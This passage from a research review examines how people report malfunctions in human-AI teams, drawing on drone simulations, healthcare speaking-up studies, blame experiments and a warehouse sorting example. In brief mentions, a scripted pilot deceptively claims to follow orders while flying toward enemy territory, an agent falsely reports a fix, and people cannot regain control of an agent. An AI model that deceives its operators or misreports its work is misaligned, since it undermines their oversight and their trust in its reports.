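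The grouping doesn't affect the comparison across all teams. All 22 teams together pushed an average of 1.48 messages per minute during system faults and 1.73 during agent failures, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This is the most secure finding in the experiment, though it is limited to these six malfunctions. The coding didn't separate reports of a malfunction, such as "the pilot has misunderstood us", from messages such as "altitude 2,000", so it is unknown whether reports also increased.

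### Trust and language after failures

Whether the agent or an underlying system failed may have affected how much people trusted the agent, though its effect on reporting is unknown. Participants in the drone experiment rated their trust in the pilot at the end of each session. Photographers began with more trust than navigators, but their trust had fallen significantly by the end of the second session, and the two roles no longer differed. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data that linked declining trust to agent failures but not to system faults.

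If that link is sound, participants separated the pilot from its equipment to some degree, even though some of the symptoms were similar. The evidence for the link is indirect because participants gave ratings only twice, after four missions and again after six more, and both sets of missions included both kinds of malfunction. They did not rate the pilot separately right after a blank screen and right after a misunderstanding.

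The photographers' decline may have been steeper because they had to negotiate with the pilot, whereas the navigators mostly sent it information. The photographers would have had more chances to notice that the pilot wasn't following. In a warehouse, a loader and a packer might similarly form different opinions of the same sorting agent, depending on how often each deals with it.

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, which also used a simulated drone and a hidden experimenter, found that trust in the agent fell over time at every level of performance and was lowest in low-performing teams. Low and medium performers also reported lower trust in their human teammates. Low trust could have been a cause or a result of poor performance. Either way, a person on a struggling team may have doubts about every teammate, human or machine, who could receive a malfunction report.

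Cohen and colleagues also examined how participants wrote about the pilot. Two experimenters read the chat live and marked messages that treated the pilot as a person (calling it "he" or "she", asking what it felt, or saying "please" or "sorry" to it) or as an object (calling it "it" or "the synthetic agent"). Both kinds of wording were rare, perhaps because participants had a sheet of suggested phrases for a pilot with a limited vocabulary. The sheet included neither kind, so participants who used such wording chose it themselves.

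People used personal language less often in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, and they used object-like language more often as the experiment went on. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people came to see the pilot as less human and more like a tool because agent failures kept happening and teams overcame them less and less often.

The data only weakly support this idea. The overall tests found no reliable change across missions in either kind of language, and the researchers present the comparisons between individual missions as exploratory. Ten missions form 45 pairs, which makes 90 comparisons across the two kinds of language. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce roughly four or five significant differences among 90 comparisons, and the paper reports seven. Four of the seven involve the tenth mission, which ended with a staged cyber-attack in which the pilot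 could claim to be following orders while it flew towards enemy territory.

The two experimenters also agreed only moderately on what counted as personal language. Their agreement was 0.51, compared with 0.74 for object-like language, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They tallied the language by mission rather than by malfunction, and every mission from the second onwards contained both a system fault and an agent failure. The tallies therefore cannot show that people changed their wording after the agent failed but not after a screen failed.

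Object-like language is probably more informative than personal language. Among 44 participants in this task, object-like language was associated with lower ratings of the pilot's trustworthiness, while personal language was unrelated to trust. Neither was related to how well the team performed. People may say "please" to a machine out of habit from writing messages, and "sorry, go back to the last target" can be a polite way to correct an agent that the writer no longer trusts.

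A change in how people see the agent could plausibly affect whom they tell about a malfunction. Someone who no longer sees the pilot as a teammate might only repeat commands instead of explaining its mistakes to it, or might complain to the other person in the room. The drone task was poorly suited to detecting this effect because only the pilot could turn the aircraft around, so the photographer had to address it even if they thought little of it.

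## Why do people speak up or stay silent about a machine's fault?

Someone who notices a malfunction may choose not to mention it. The drone experiments reveal little about that choice, because photographers had to write to the pilot anyway to get a usable picture. Research on human teams has examined the choice more directly, mostly in healthcare, where an unmentioned mistake can kill a patient.

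*An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) quotes influential definitions that treat both voice and silence as deliberate choices. Under these definitions, a loader who never spots the York parcels is unaware rather than silent. Voice and silence can also occur together. Someone worried about a colleague might make a neutral remark about behavior at work without naming the colleague, much as a loader might say only "bay 6 is busy today".

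Whether people speak depends partly on psychological safety. The definition that Lyons and colleagues quote covers embarrassment and rejection as well as punishment.

### What people fear

*Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed Ibero-American healthcare students. In the experienced group, 88 per cent had worried about a patient's safety at least once in the previous four weeks. About 69 per cent had stopped a colleague from making a potentially harmful error, and roughly four in ten had kept quiet when they saw a patient at risk. The last two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some students had probably done both.

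The students' most common barrier to speaking up was fear of a bad reaction from professionals or mentors. The second was doubt about how to say it, and the third was uncertainty about how the unit manager would respond. Fear of negative reactions was also the most common barrier in *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version*, reported by 129 of 314 respondents (41 per cent).

People may fear several kinds of bad reaction to speaking up. Nurses in *South Korean Nurses’ Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* feared damaging their relationships, and felt that raising someone else's mistake looked like meddling. They had spoken up when they were the senior person, but found it hard to challenge doctors or senior nurses. In *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*, staff feared retaliation and being labelled "problematic",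 and some doubted that anyone would investigate a complaint properly. Many of their comments were about bullying, which is probably more dangerous to report than a technical fault.

Nurse managers in *The ideal-reality gap* said one drawback of speaking up is that whoever raises a problem often ends up having to solve it.

Fear of being wrong is harder to separate from other reasons for silence. The nurse managers said that some nurses did not recognise a hazard or could not explain it clearly, but those are gaps in skill. The student survey asked about barriers such as competence and self-confidence, which are more closely related to this fear. Neither source shows how often people suspect a problem but keep quiet in case they are mistaken.

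Lainidi and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of speaking up and staying silent, covering 122,009 people, nearly half of them from a single British sample. Most of the studies asked staff about their own behavior at one point in time. This is a weakness because people who kept quiet for some other reason may cite fear afterwards, since it sounds better than indifference.

### When a machine is at fault

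Some of these fears seem not to apply when a machine is at fault. The sorting agent has no feelings to hurt and no say over anyone's promotion, so people might report it more readily than they would report a colleague. Lyons and colleagues suggest that human-autonomy teams may make people feel safer about reporting uncomfortable information, because autonomous systems don't judge anyone. They cite promising research on robots that help children with autism and virtual agents that support soldiers with post-traumatic stress. Those examples concern how people behave with a machine, not whether they would tell a shift lead that the machine has gone wrong.

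People may also tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes a poll of staff in a hospital radiology department about reading scans for knee arthritis. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3 per cent of cases from human readers but only 6.8 per cent from AI. People who tolerate fewer errors have more reason to complain, but the poll did not cover whether they would.

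People who report a machine's fault to another person still have most of the fears they would have about reporting a colleague's. A shift lead can be annoyed, ignore the message or tell the loader who sent it to sort out the problem. The loader can also be wrong, and a false alarm about a machine that everyone else trusts may be just as embarrassing as one about a colleague. People worry much less about hurting whoever is at fault, unless a colleague set up the agent or persuaded the firm to buy it.

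The opposite prediction is that machines are harder to report because their faults reflect on their supervisors. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a model in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. An agent's supervisor usually has that duty and may appear to outsiders to have had the ability. The paper uses "moral crumple zone" for the excessive responsibility that can fall on the nearest human operator. Participants in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) similarly held that AI could do the work but a human was still responsible for the result.

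If so, people who report on the agent are also partly reporting on themselves. Lainidi and colleagues note that researchers have linked silence in healthcare to hiding one's own errors as well as covering for other people's.

Both predictions could hold in the same warehouse. The packer had nothing to do with the instruction about bay 6, so can mention the York parcels freely. The loader wrote the instruction and may wonder whether the shift lead will ask to see it.

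Research on blame can show whether people hold a human responsible when a machine on the team may have malfunctioned, but not what that human does next. A loader who feels responsible might report the problem at once out of duty or hide it out of embarrassment.

### Who gets the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that blame shifts towards the human. In four online studies, a total of 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The human's teammate was an AI system in some versions and another employee in others. The story did not indicate which member had caused the mistake.

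Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant the human was more responsible. In some studies the human was the participant, and in others an employee in the story.

| Study | Human being judged | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
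| 3 | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

In every comparison, the human received 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. In the first study, people paired with an AI still assigned themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility, and people paired with a colleague assigned themselves even less. In the third and fourth studies, people paired with an AI assigned themselves more than half.

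Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants in the second study thought the AI was less free to choose its actions than a human teammate, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the effect's 12 points. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the answer they had already given. In the fourth study, ratings of how much of a mind the teammate had did not explain the effect.

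All of these cases were hypothetical. In each one, somebody had already traced the mistake to the team, so there was nothing left to report. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated responsibility, not behavior such as willingness to report errors.

The Korean questionnaire gives some reason to doubt that answers about imagined cases predict what people do. Respondents pictured a consultant examining a wound without gloves or clean hands, and rated how likely they were to speak up. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with how much they said they spoke up at work, so one explains about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Answers to the bank stories may be an even weaker guide to speaking up, because those stories were not about it.

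*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no general shift of blame towards the human. Its three studies, with 628 participants, also used imagined cases, about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each case, a person and a machine acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that conformed, and the difference was similar for people and machines. In the third, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, whichever of them was human.

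These results are consistent with the bank studies if it matters how much people know about who went wrong. Meier and colleagues specified who had broken a norm, while the bank stories left participants to guess. A study of almost 5,000 people, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, fits this reading. When only one of two drivers in a shared-control car made an error, respondents blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but they blamed the human more when both made errors. However, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites another experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

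If the same holds at work, evidence about the cause could affect whether people speak up as well as whom they tell. A loader who can use the agent's record to show that the agent misread a clear instruction would have less to fear than one who can only point to parcels in the wrong bay. Nobody seems to have tested this.

People's expectations of machines also matter. *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), a study of imagined cases with 48 participants, found that people who believed more strongly in perfect automation blamed the AI more and the human analyst less. Some of the drone participants Cooke describes had similarly high expectations but assumed that the mistakes must be their own. One possible explanation is that faith in a machine makes people slow to suspect it, but harsh on it once they know its work was flawed.

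People who had carried out a task with a helper also tended to see machines as less responsible than humans. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants working in a simulated chemical plant gave a human helper an average responsibility rating of 4.42 and an AI 2.81. A simpler decision-support system got 2.80, so calling the machine an AI made almost no difference.

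### Rank and a human face

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), participants also judged an agent they had just worked with. Thirty-one people each played 24 short rounds of an air-traffic game, guiding aircraft past a danger zone while an agent recommended routes. The agent looked either human-like or machine-like and wore one, two or three stars, while the participant always had two. After each round, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the agent was to blame for errors and problems.

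Participants blamed the human-like agent more when it wore three stars than when it wore one, by 0.62 points overall and 0.92 in hard rounds. Rank made no significant difference to how much they blamed the machine-like agent. Gall and Stanton suggest that people apply the social rules of human hierarchies to agents that look human, and so blame a superior more than a subordinate.

The evidence about rank is shaky. Participants rated whether each agent seemed more like a leader or a follower, and the average ratings were almost the same for every rank. Gall and Stanton therefore urge caution about all their findings on rank. Some participants wrote that they had "expected more from 3-star agents", so at least a few had noticed the stars. Perhaps the stars raised expectations without making the agents seem more like leaders.

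Gall and Stanton also conclude that people blame themselves more when the agent looks human and ranks low. Their scale doesn't support this, because it measured only how much people blamed the agent. Someone who blames the agent less may blame themselves more, or may just think the round was difficult. Difficulty affected the ratings far more than rank or appearance did.

The game measured trust by what participants did with the agent's advice, but it measured blame with a rating, and participants had nobody to report a bad recommendation to. If people do go easier on an agent that looks junior, they might report it less because they expect it to make mistakes, or more because correcting a subordinate feels normal. The experiment can't show which is true.

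### Calling the agent an employee

Some firms now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) observed managers to test whether this changes how they check an agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then analysed an experiment with 813 of them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors, and could highlight, flag and comment.

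Everyone in the same field got the same documents. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers who had said beforehand that their organisation already listed AI agents on its charts, as 23 per cent of those in the original survey had. The results for these managers were as follows:

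| Outcome | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.07 lower (16%) |
| Asked for another reviewer at a possible cost | 50% | 22 points higher (44%) |
| Accountability given to themselves | 51% | 9 points lower |
| Accountability given to the AI | 19% | 8 points higher |

The detection score combines the share of errors a manager flagged with the share of flags that were correct. It doesn't separate noticing from reporting, since a manager who saw an error and didn't flag it would score the same as one who missed it.

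In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles told Dunham (2026) that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but that if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve did. By this reasoning, managers check an AI employee's work less because they feel it is somebody else's.

Wiles and colleagues use "escalation" to mean asking another person to review the documents. Escalating isn't quite the same as reporting a malfunction, because a manager can ask for a second reviewer without suggesting that anything is wrong with the AI. In Fortune (2026), Kropp, a co-author, described the extra requests as "passing the buck", which creates work for someone else. Wiles told Dunham that the managers seemed to feel "it's already not my job".

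A kinder interpretation is that managers may have checked less carefully when the label was "AI employee" and then asked for another reviewer, which was sensible under the experiment's incentives. They gained three tickets for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers in this subgroup caught only 37 per cent of errors on average when the label was "AI tool", and about 7 percentage points fewer when it was "AI employee", so many were right to ask. The employee label also made managers' decisions about 17 percentage points more likely to match how well they had done.

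A small penalty can also make people much less likely to request another reviewer. Among all managers with the "AI tool" label, 97 per cent asked for one when there was no penalty, compared with 46 per cent when a needless request could lose them tickets. The lost tickets represent the consequences of a false alarm at work, but not the embarrassment of raising one.

In the main statistical model, managers whose organisation charts include AI agents asked for another reviewer an estimated 23 or so percentage points more often for drafts by ALEX-3, an AI agent, than for drafts by Alex, a human employee. This fits the idea that people hesitate less to question a machine's work than a colleague's. But Alex was fictional, so reluctance to upset a colleague may not be the reason.

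In the same model, managers in these organisations took about 6 points less accountability for the AI employee's drafts than for the human employee's, whereas the bank studies found that people took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. In other organisations, managers took about 4 points more accountability for the AI employee's drafts, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nyilasy and colleagues had suggested that their effect might reverse if an AI seemed to have broad authority of its own, and a place on the organisation chart could give that impression.

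The subgroup results need some caution. The subgroup contained about 190 managers, around 60 per label, if its share was the same in the experiment as in the survey. The evidence that accountability shifted more in these organisations than in others passed only a lenient statistical test. The organisations also chose to list their agents, so another feature of them may have produced the effects. Wiles and colleagues checked managers' daily use of AI, the technology industry and company size, and none of these reproduced the pattern.

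According to a summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by some of the same researchers, managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The summary mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers but not that the figure comes from a subgroup. In the March 2026 draft of the research paper, the average effect on the share of errors caught was less than half a percentage point. This experiment gives a firm that has not put agents on its organisation chart little reason to expect that the word "employee" alone would make its managers miss more errors.

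## Whom do people tell: the agent, a teammate or a supervisor?

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whom managers told of their doubts when they asked for another review of an AI employee's drafts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says the request went to a superior manager, while Fortune says it went to another employee. Wiles and colleagues write only of "additional review". The recipient matters because a colleague can recheck a document, but a superior can usually also take the agent off the job.

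Wiles and colleagues also asked managers how willing they were to give feedback or coaching to the source of the drafts, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring whether people would tell the agent itself. Their answers did not clearly differ by whether the source was labelled an "AI tool", "AI employee" or "human employee".

No published experiment appears to have let people choose freely whether to tell the agent, a teammate or a supervisor about a malfunction. The available evidence comes from studies of who consults whom and from the practical differences between these recipients.

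### What each recipient can do

In the warehouse, the loader who finds York parcels in bay 6 has four possible recipients:

| Recipient | What the loader can learn | What the recipient can fix | What telling them costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting agent | What data the scanner sent and which instruction the agent is following | A misread instruction | One typed message, plus any time lost if it achieves nothing |
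| Packer | Whether the printed labels are right | Usually nothing, but the packer can set York parcels aside | An interruption on the belt |
| Shift lead | Whether other bays have the same problem | Can stop the agent or call maintenance | A walk across the floor, and perhaps some embarrassment |
| Maintenance contractor | How this kind of scanner tends to fail | The scanner | A fee and a wait |

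Telling the agent takes the least effort, and the agent holds a record that nobody else has. Sometimes it can also do the repair, as the agents usually did in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. However, telling an agent about a problem doesn't guarantee that it will change what it is doing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, has a category for cases in which someone recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent or hand the task to a human, but does not regain control. If someone tells only the agent, other people may not know that there is a problem.

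The packer can rarely fix anything, but can say whether the labels were right when the parcels went onto the belt. That would help the loader decide whom to tell next, and asking a peer is less awkward than raising a false alarm with the supervisor.

The risk of telling a supervisor depends on the supervisor as well as the rank. An opinion piece in UNLEASH (2026) cites research by Morrison, See and Pan, who found that employees were more likely to stay silent when they felt powerless and less likely to when the person they would tell seemed open. The same piece argues that employees judge whether it is safe to report AI problems by what happens to the first few people who do. Two shift leads with the same authority could therefore receive very different numbers of reports about misrouted parcels.

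The loader can also tell several recipients at once. This protects against a wrong guess about the cause, but it interrupts more people, and each may assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

### Knowing who knows what

The loader has to know about these differences to use them. Psychologists call a team's shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". Daniel Wegner and colleagues introduced the idea in 1985 to explain how people who live or work together can remember more than any one of them could alone, because each person knows whom to ask for what they don't know themselves.

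*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) describes three parts of transactive memory: recognising what each member is expert in (specialization), trusting that expertise (credibility), and dividing the work accordingly (coordination). A loader might know that the packer understands the scanner but doubt the packer's judgment, and so go to the shift lead instead.

Transactive memory, or team members' knowledge of who knows what, should guide the choice of recipient because a report is only useful if it reaches someone who can interpret it or act on it. When reporting a malfunction, people also need to know who has the authority to act. For example, a loader might report a faulty scanner to a packer who knows exactly why it fails but can't order the line to stop.

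Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work, and found that they often approached the AI before another person, even though they doubted its output and added their own checks. One participant described getting an error from code, asking the AI to correct it, trying again, getting another error and asking again. This participant was repeatedly reporting malfunctions to the agent, but the interviews mostly covered ordinary work and did not compare reporting to the agent with reporting to a teammate or supervisor.

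The participants had much more information about the AI's abilities than the AI had about theirs. It could use what they told it about themselves within one conversation, but one participant said that in a different chat "it's lost again". An agent with no lasting record of who does what cannot easily redirect a report. If the loader takes a scanner problem to the packer by mistake, the packer can say that the contractor deals with scanners. The agent may lack this information unless its designers have supplied it. A memory that carries over between conversations would reduce this problem.

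*When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) argues that software teams maintain their transactive memory, or knowledge of who knows what, by consulting colleagues, so developers who take their questions to an AI may lose some of that knowledge. The argument is theoretical and concerns everyday questions, but if it is right, people who rely most on an agent may be the least sure whom to tell when it malfunctions.

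### Consulting a machine, then telling a colleague

The best direct observations of people using a machine's information and then speaking up come from intensive care. *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) studied 180 doctors and nurses from a Swiss teaching hospital, randomly assigned to 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock or multiple injuries with a collapsed lung.

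The AI agent was a real ventilator that continuously read the patient's data and adjusted the breathing support by itself. Every participant had used it for at least six months. Unlike the drones in the drone experiments, it had no hidden operator.

A coder who did not know the hypotheses logged from the videos who did what, to whom, when and for how long. The 9,850 logged events fell into five categories: asking a colleague for information, looking up information on the ventilator, reading other equipment, proposing a new diagnosis, and speaking up. Speaking up meant voicing doubt about what a teammate said or did, or contradicting it. A second coder checked a tenth of the data. Two senior doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median into 22 higher and 23 lower performers.

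The researchers then tested whether one kind of event directly followed another more often than chance would predict. In this table, positive scores mean more often and negative scores mean less often. Scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

| First event | Next event | Higher performers | Lower performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator | Spoke up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
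| Asked a colleague | Spoke up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulted the ventilator | Proposed a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague | Proposed a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

Higher-performing teams were more likely to consult the AI just before speaking up to colleagues, but they did not speak up significantly more often overall (an average of 5.7 times per 20 minutes, compared with 4.7 for lower-performing teams). *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) summarises the study as showing that, among higher-performing teams, people spoke up more often when the AI was integrated as a source of knowledge. That wording suggests a comparison between teams with and without the AI, which the study didn't make because every team had the ventilator.

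The difference between better and worse teams looks fairly solid for speaking up. A rough calculation from the scores suggests that a gap as large as that between 5.09 and 0.87 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap for new diagnoses could easily be. The paper reports the score of 1.55 as significant, although it is below the paper's own threshold. Even the result for speaking up depends on treating thousands of events from 45 teams as independent, so a few talkative teams could have had a large influence on it.

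Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel safer voicing a doubt based on information from an AI, because they are less exposed to personal blame, but they did not measure how safe anyone felt. People may have spoken up simply because the ventilator's readings contradicted a colleague's diagnosis. In one example, a clinician rejects a diagnosis and points to the patient's breathing pattern on the ventilator. The published comparison is with asking colleagues, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary monitor would have prompted as many objections.

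The scores compare how often each sequence occurred with what the overall frequencies predict, so if doubts follow the ventilator more often than predicted, they have to follow something else less often. The negative scores for asking a colleague therefore don't necessarily mean that talking to people discouraged dissent.

In this study the ventilator worked properly, and people spoke up about their colleagues' mistakes. The AI provided evidence, but nobody reported a fault in it or reported one to it. The findings apply most closely to a loader who reads in the agent's record that York parcels are registering as Leeds and tells the shift lead. Having the record might make that conversation easier, but a wrong record could lead the loader to confidently report the wrong fault.

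### New recipients for unfamiliar problems

Teams can discover useful recipients by trying them. Lematta looked for this in the drone reconnaissance task by counting messages whose content, sender or recipient was new to the team, excluding routine coordination about targets. In one of his examples, a person asks the pilot for information it can't provide and learns to look elsewhere, in effect correcting the team's transactive memory.

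The analysis covered 19 teams. The five high performers averaged 45.6 new messages per mission, the seven middle performers 22.5, and the seven low performers 36.5. Only the difference between high and middle performers was significant, and Lematta used a lenient threshold because the sample was small. Since high and low performers did not differ significantly, trying new combinations isn't a reliable sign of a good team. Lematta suggests that the low performers' new messages may have been badly timed or irrelevant.

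New messages were also more common when teams met unfamiliar problems:

| Missions | What the team faced | Average new messages per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No malfunction | 42.8 |
| 2–4 | Each malfunction for the first time | 38.4 |
| 5–9 | The same malfunctions again | 29.3 |
| 10 | Familiar malfunctions and a new cyber-attack | 44.7 |

Some of the decline in new messages must be due to practice, since almost everything a team says is new at the start. The first mission had no malfunctions but more new messages than the average for the next three. Practice can't explain the jump in the tenth mission, which Lematta reasonably takes as a sign that novelty mattered.

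The cyber-attack was the only malfunction that teams could overcome by contacting "intelligence", an experimenter outside the team of three. This was the closest thing to escalation in the experiment, and it may have raised the count because teams had little reason to contact intelligence before. However, the counts combine new recipients with new wording, so a photographer who complained to the pilot in new words would add as much to the total as one who reported the attack to intelligence for the first time.

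### Telling the agent more while trusting it less

A later drone experiment suggests that a teammate's need for information can matter more than trust when people decide whom to tell. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues analysed teams that flew one mission without malfunctions and then four with them. A hidden experimenter again played the pilot. The researchers counted how often participants sent information unasked because they expected a teammate to need it. Participants also rated their trust in each teammate after the first and last missions.

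According to the paper's abstract, this unprompted information increased between the two humans once malfunctions began but decreased between humans and the agent. The results section reports an increase to the agent too, although the photographer's increase narrowly missed significance. Bhatti (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, a thesis on the same data, gives averages that settle the matter. Combining its three training groups gives these figures for 28 teams, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

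| Sender and recipient | Messages, no malfunctions | Messages, malfunctions | Sender's trust in recipient, before | Sender's trust in recipient, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator to agent | 1.14 | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Navigator to photographer | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.26 | 3.54 |
| Photographer to agent | 0 | 0.22 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| Photographer to navigator | 0 | 0.38 | 3.54 | 3.58 |

Navigators sent the agent about two and a half times as much unprompted information after malfunctions began, while their average trust in it fell slightly. The agent, as pilot, needed the information to fly, and often only the navigator had it. Similarly, a loader may keep typing instructions to a sorting agent they have stopped trusting, because nobody else can change where it sends the parcels.

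Communication between the humans may also have increased for practical reasons. One malfunction cut communication in one direction between the photographer and the pilot, so messages may have gone through the navigator instead. The thesis's example of unprompted information is a navigator giving the pilot details of the next waypoint, which isn't a malfunction report.

The link with trust is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Bhatti tested whether people trusted a teammate more when that teammate sent them more information, not whether people send information to those they trust. Among the humans, the three correlations he could calculate were −0.02, 0.06 and 0.17, none significant. A more complicated model showed a positive link during malfunctions, at moderate levels of information, but the whole model explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in trust.

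Bhatti and colleagues conclude that unprompted information was associated with greater trust between humans but not with trust in the agent. But the script never had the agent volunteer information, so the experiment couldn't test whether doing so would have increased people's trust in it.

Before flying, nine of the 28 teams learned which teammates had which information, which is part of transactive memory. During malfunctions, their navigators sent the agent an average of 4.6 unprompted messages per mission, compared with about 2 in each of the other two groups. This is weak evidence that knowing who needs what affects whom people tell, because these teams were already sending more before the malfunctions, and during their training the pilot also sent information early and repeated its requests. Bhatti did not test the difference between the groups, and individual teams varied greatly.

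### When the recipient is decided in advance

In much of this research, the recipient of a report was set before the malfunction began. Lematta's participants could communicate only by text chat, and each had a guide sheet for doing so effectively. Every sample message on the sheets was addressed to the pilot, and the sheets warned against sending teammates unnecessary information. The photographer's sheet included "Go back to H-area" for use after a missed photograph. In one scripted failure, the pilot flew on too early, and a photographer who sent that line was following instructions rather than choosing to tell the agent instead of a human teammate.

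A chain of command has a similar effect. In Kim's simulated combat mission, the coordinator could contact maintenance support, so the coordinator was the obvious person for an operator to tell about a broken vehicle. If all the operators had told the coordinator, it would have shown that they understood the arrangement, but not whom they would have preferred to tell.

Designers can also build the route into software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a medical system in which one agent passes a problem to a second "caregiver" agent, which decides whether to involve a human clinician. A fixed route can spare people from having to guess whom to tell, which may be a relief under pressure. But each recipient can stop the report from going further. If the shift lead dismisses the York parcels as a packing mistake, the contractor never hears about the scanner.

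A single chat room that everyone reads also removes the choice of whom to tell. A loader who types "York is in bay 6 again" tells the agent, the packer and the shift lead at once. A researcher could tell from the log how quickly the loader reported the problem, but not which recipient they had in mind.

To let participants choose freely whom to tell, an experiment would need separate channels to the agent, a teammate and a supervisor, all open throughout and about equally easy to use. Participants would learn what each recipient could do, but the experimenter couldn't use the instructions or sample messages to direct them to a recipient. They would also need to be able to continue the task without reporting, as the loader can by moving parcels by hand. Otherwise, their first message might only show whose help they needed to finish.

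The agent, teammate and supervisor would have to differ in what they could fix. Telling the agent should work for some malfunctions and fail for others, so that always choosing the agent would have a drawback. The agent's replies would need to depend on what the participant had written, because participants would soon learn to tell someone else if it always gave the same refusal. The researchers could then vary the supervisor's manner, or the penalty for a false alarm, while keeping the malfunction the same.

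Bienefeld and colleagues have already logged the sender, receiver, time and type of each act. Such a log would be enough to show whom a participant told first and whom they tried next. As in a study of error source, researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought had gone wrong, ideally just after the first report.

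## When does talking directly to the agent delay the fix?

Typing a message to the sorting agent is the easiest way for the loader to report York parcels in bay 6, but it can delay the repair. Every exchange takes time, and the agent may misread the complaint. If the scanner is at fault, the agent may be unable to detect the problem or do anything about it. While the loader waits for a reply, the shift lead, who could call maintenance, hasn't been told about the problem.

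Telling the agent first can delay the fix, but the agent may also solve the problem in seconds. Researchers have hardly measured this delay. In the review by Kargarnovin and colleagues, communication is the first topic listed for only eight of the 104 studies. No published experiment appears to have compared resolution times for people who told the agent first and people who went straight to a human. Simple arithmetic shows what the delay depends on, and a few experiments address parts of the question.

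### When the agent is worth trying first

Let *t* be the time the loader spends with the agent, *s* the time a human fix takes once the loader asks for one, and *p* the chance that the agent can fix the problem. Going straight to the shift lead takes *s*. Trying the agent first takes *t*, plus *s* if the agent fails, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The average is therefore *t* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

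This is less than *s* only if *t* is less than *ps*, so the time spent with the agent must be less than the human time it is expected to save.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that talking to the agent takes 40 seconds and a human fix takes 120. The agent can usually correct a misread instruction, so *p* is 0.8. It can rarely fix a faulty scanner, though a restart occasionally works, so *p* is 0.1.

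| What went wrong | Chance the agent can fix it | Agent first, on average | Straight to the shift lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction (agent failure) | 0.8 | 64 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Faulty scanner (system fault) | 0.1 | 148 seconds | 120 seconds |

Messaging the agent directly saves 56 seconds if it can fix the problem and wastes 28 seconds if it can't. On average, this delays the fix when the chance that the agent can fix the problem is below one in three.

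The loader usually doesn't know which of the two causes applies. If both seem equally likely, the agent's chance of success is 0.45, and trying the agent first takes 106 seconds on average, which is still quicker than going straight to the shift lead.

All of this assumes that the loader can tell after 40 seconds whether the message worked. If the agent wrongly replies that it has fixed the problem, as in the earlier example, messaging the agent first takes longer.

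### What a conversation costs

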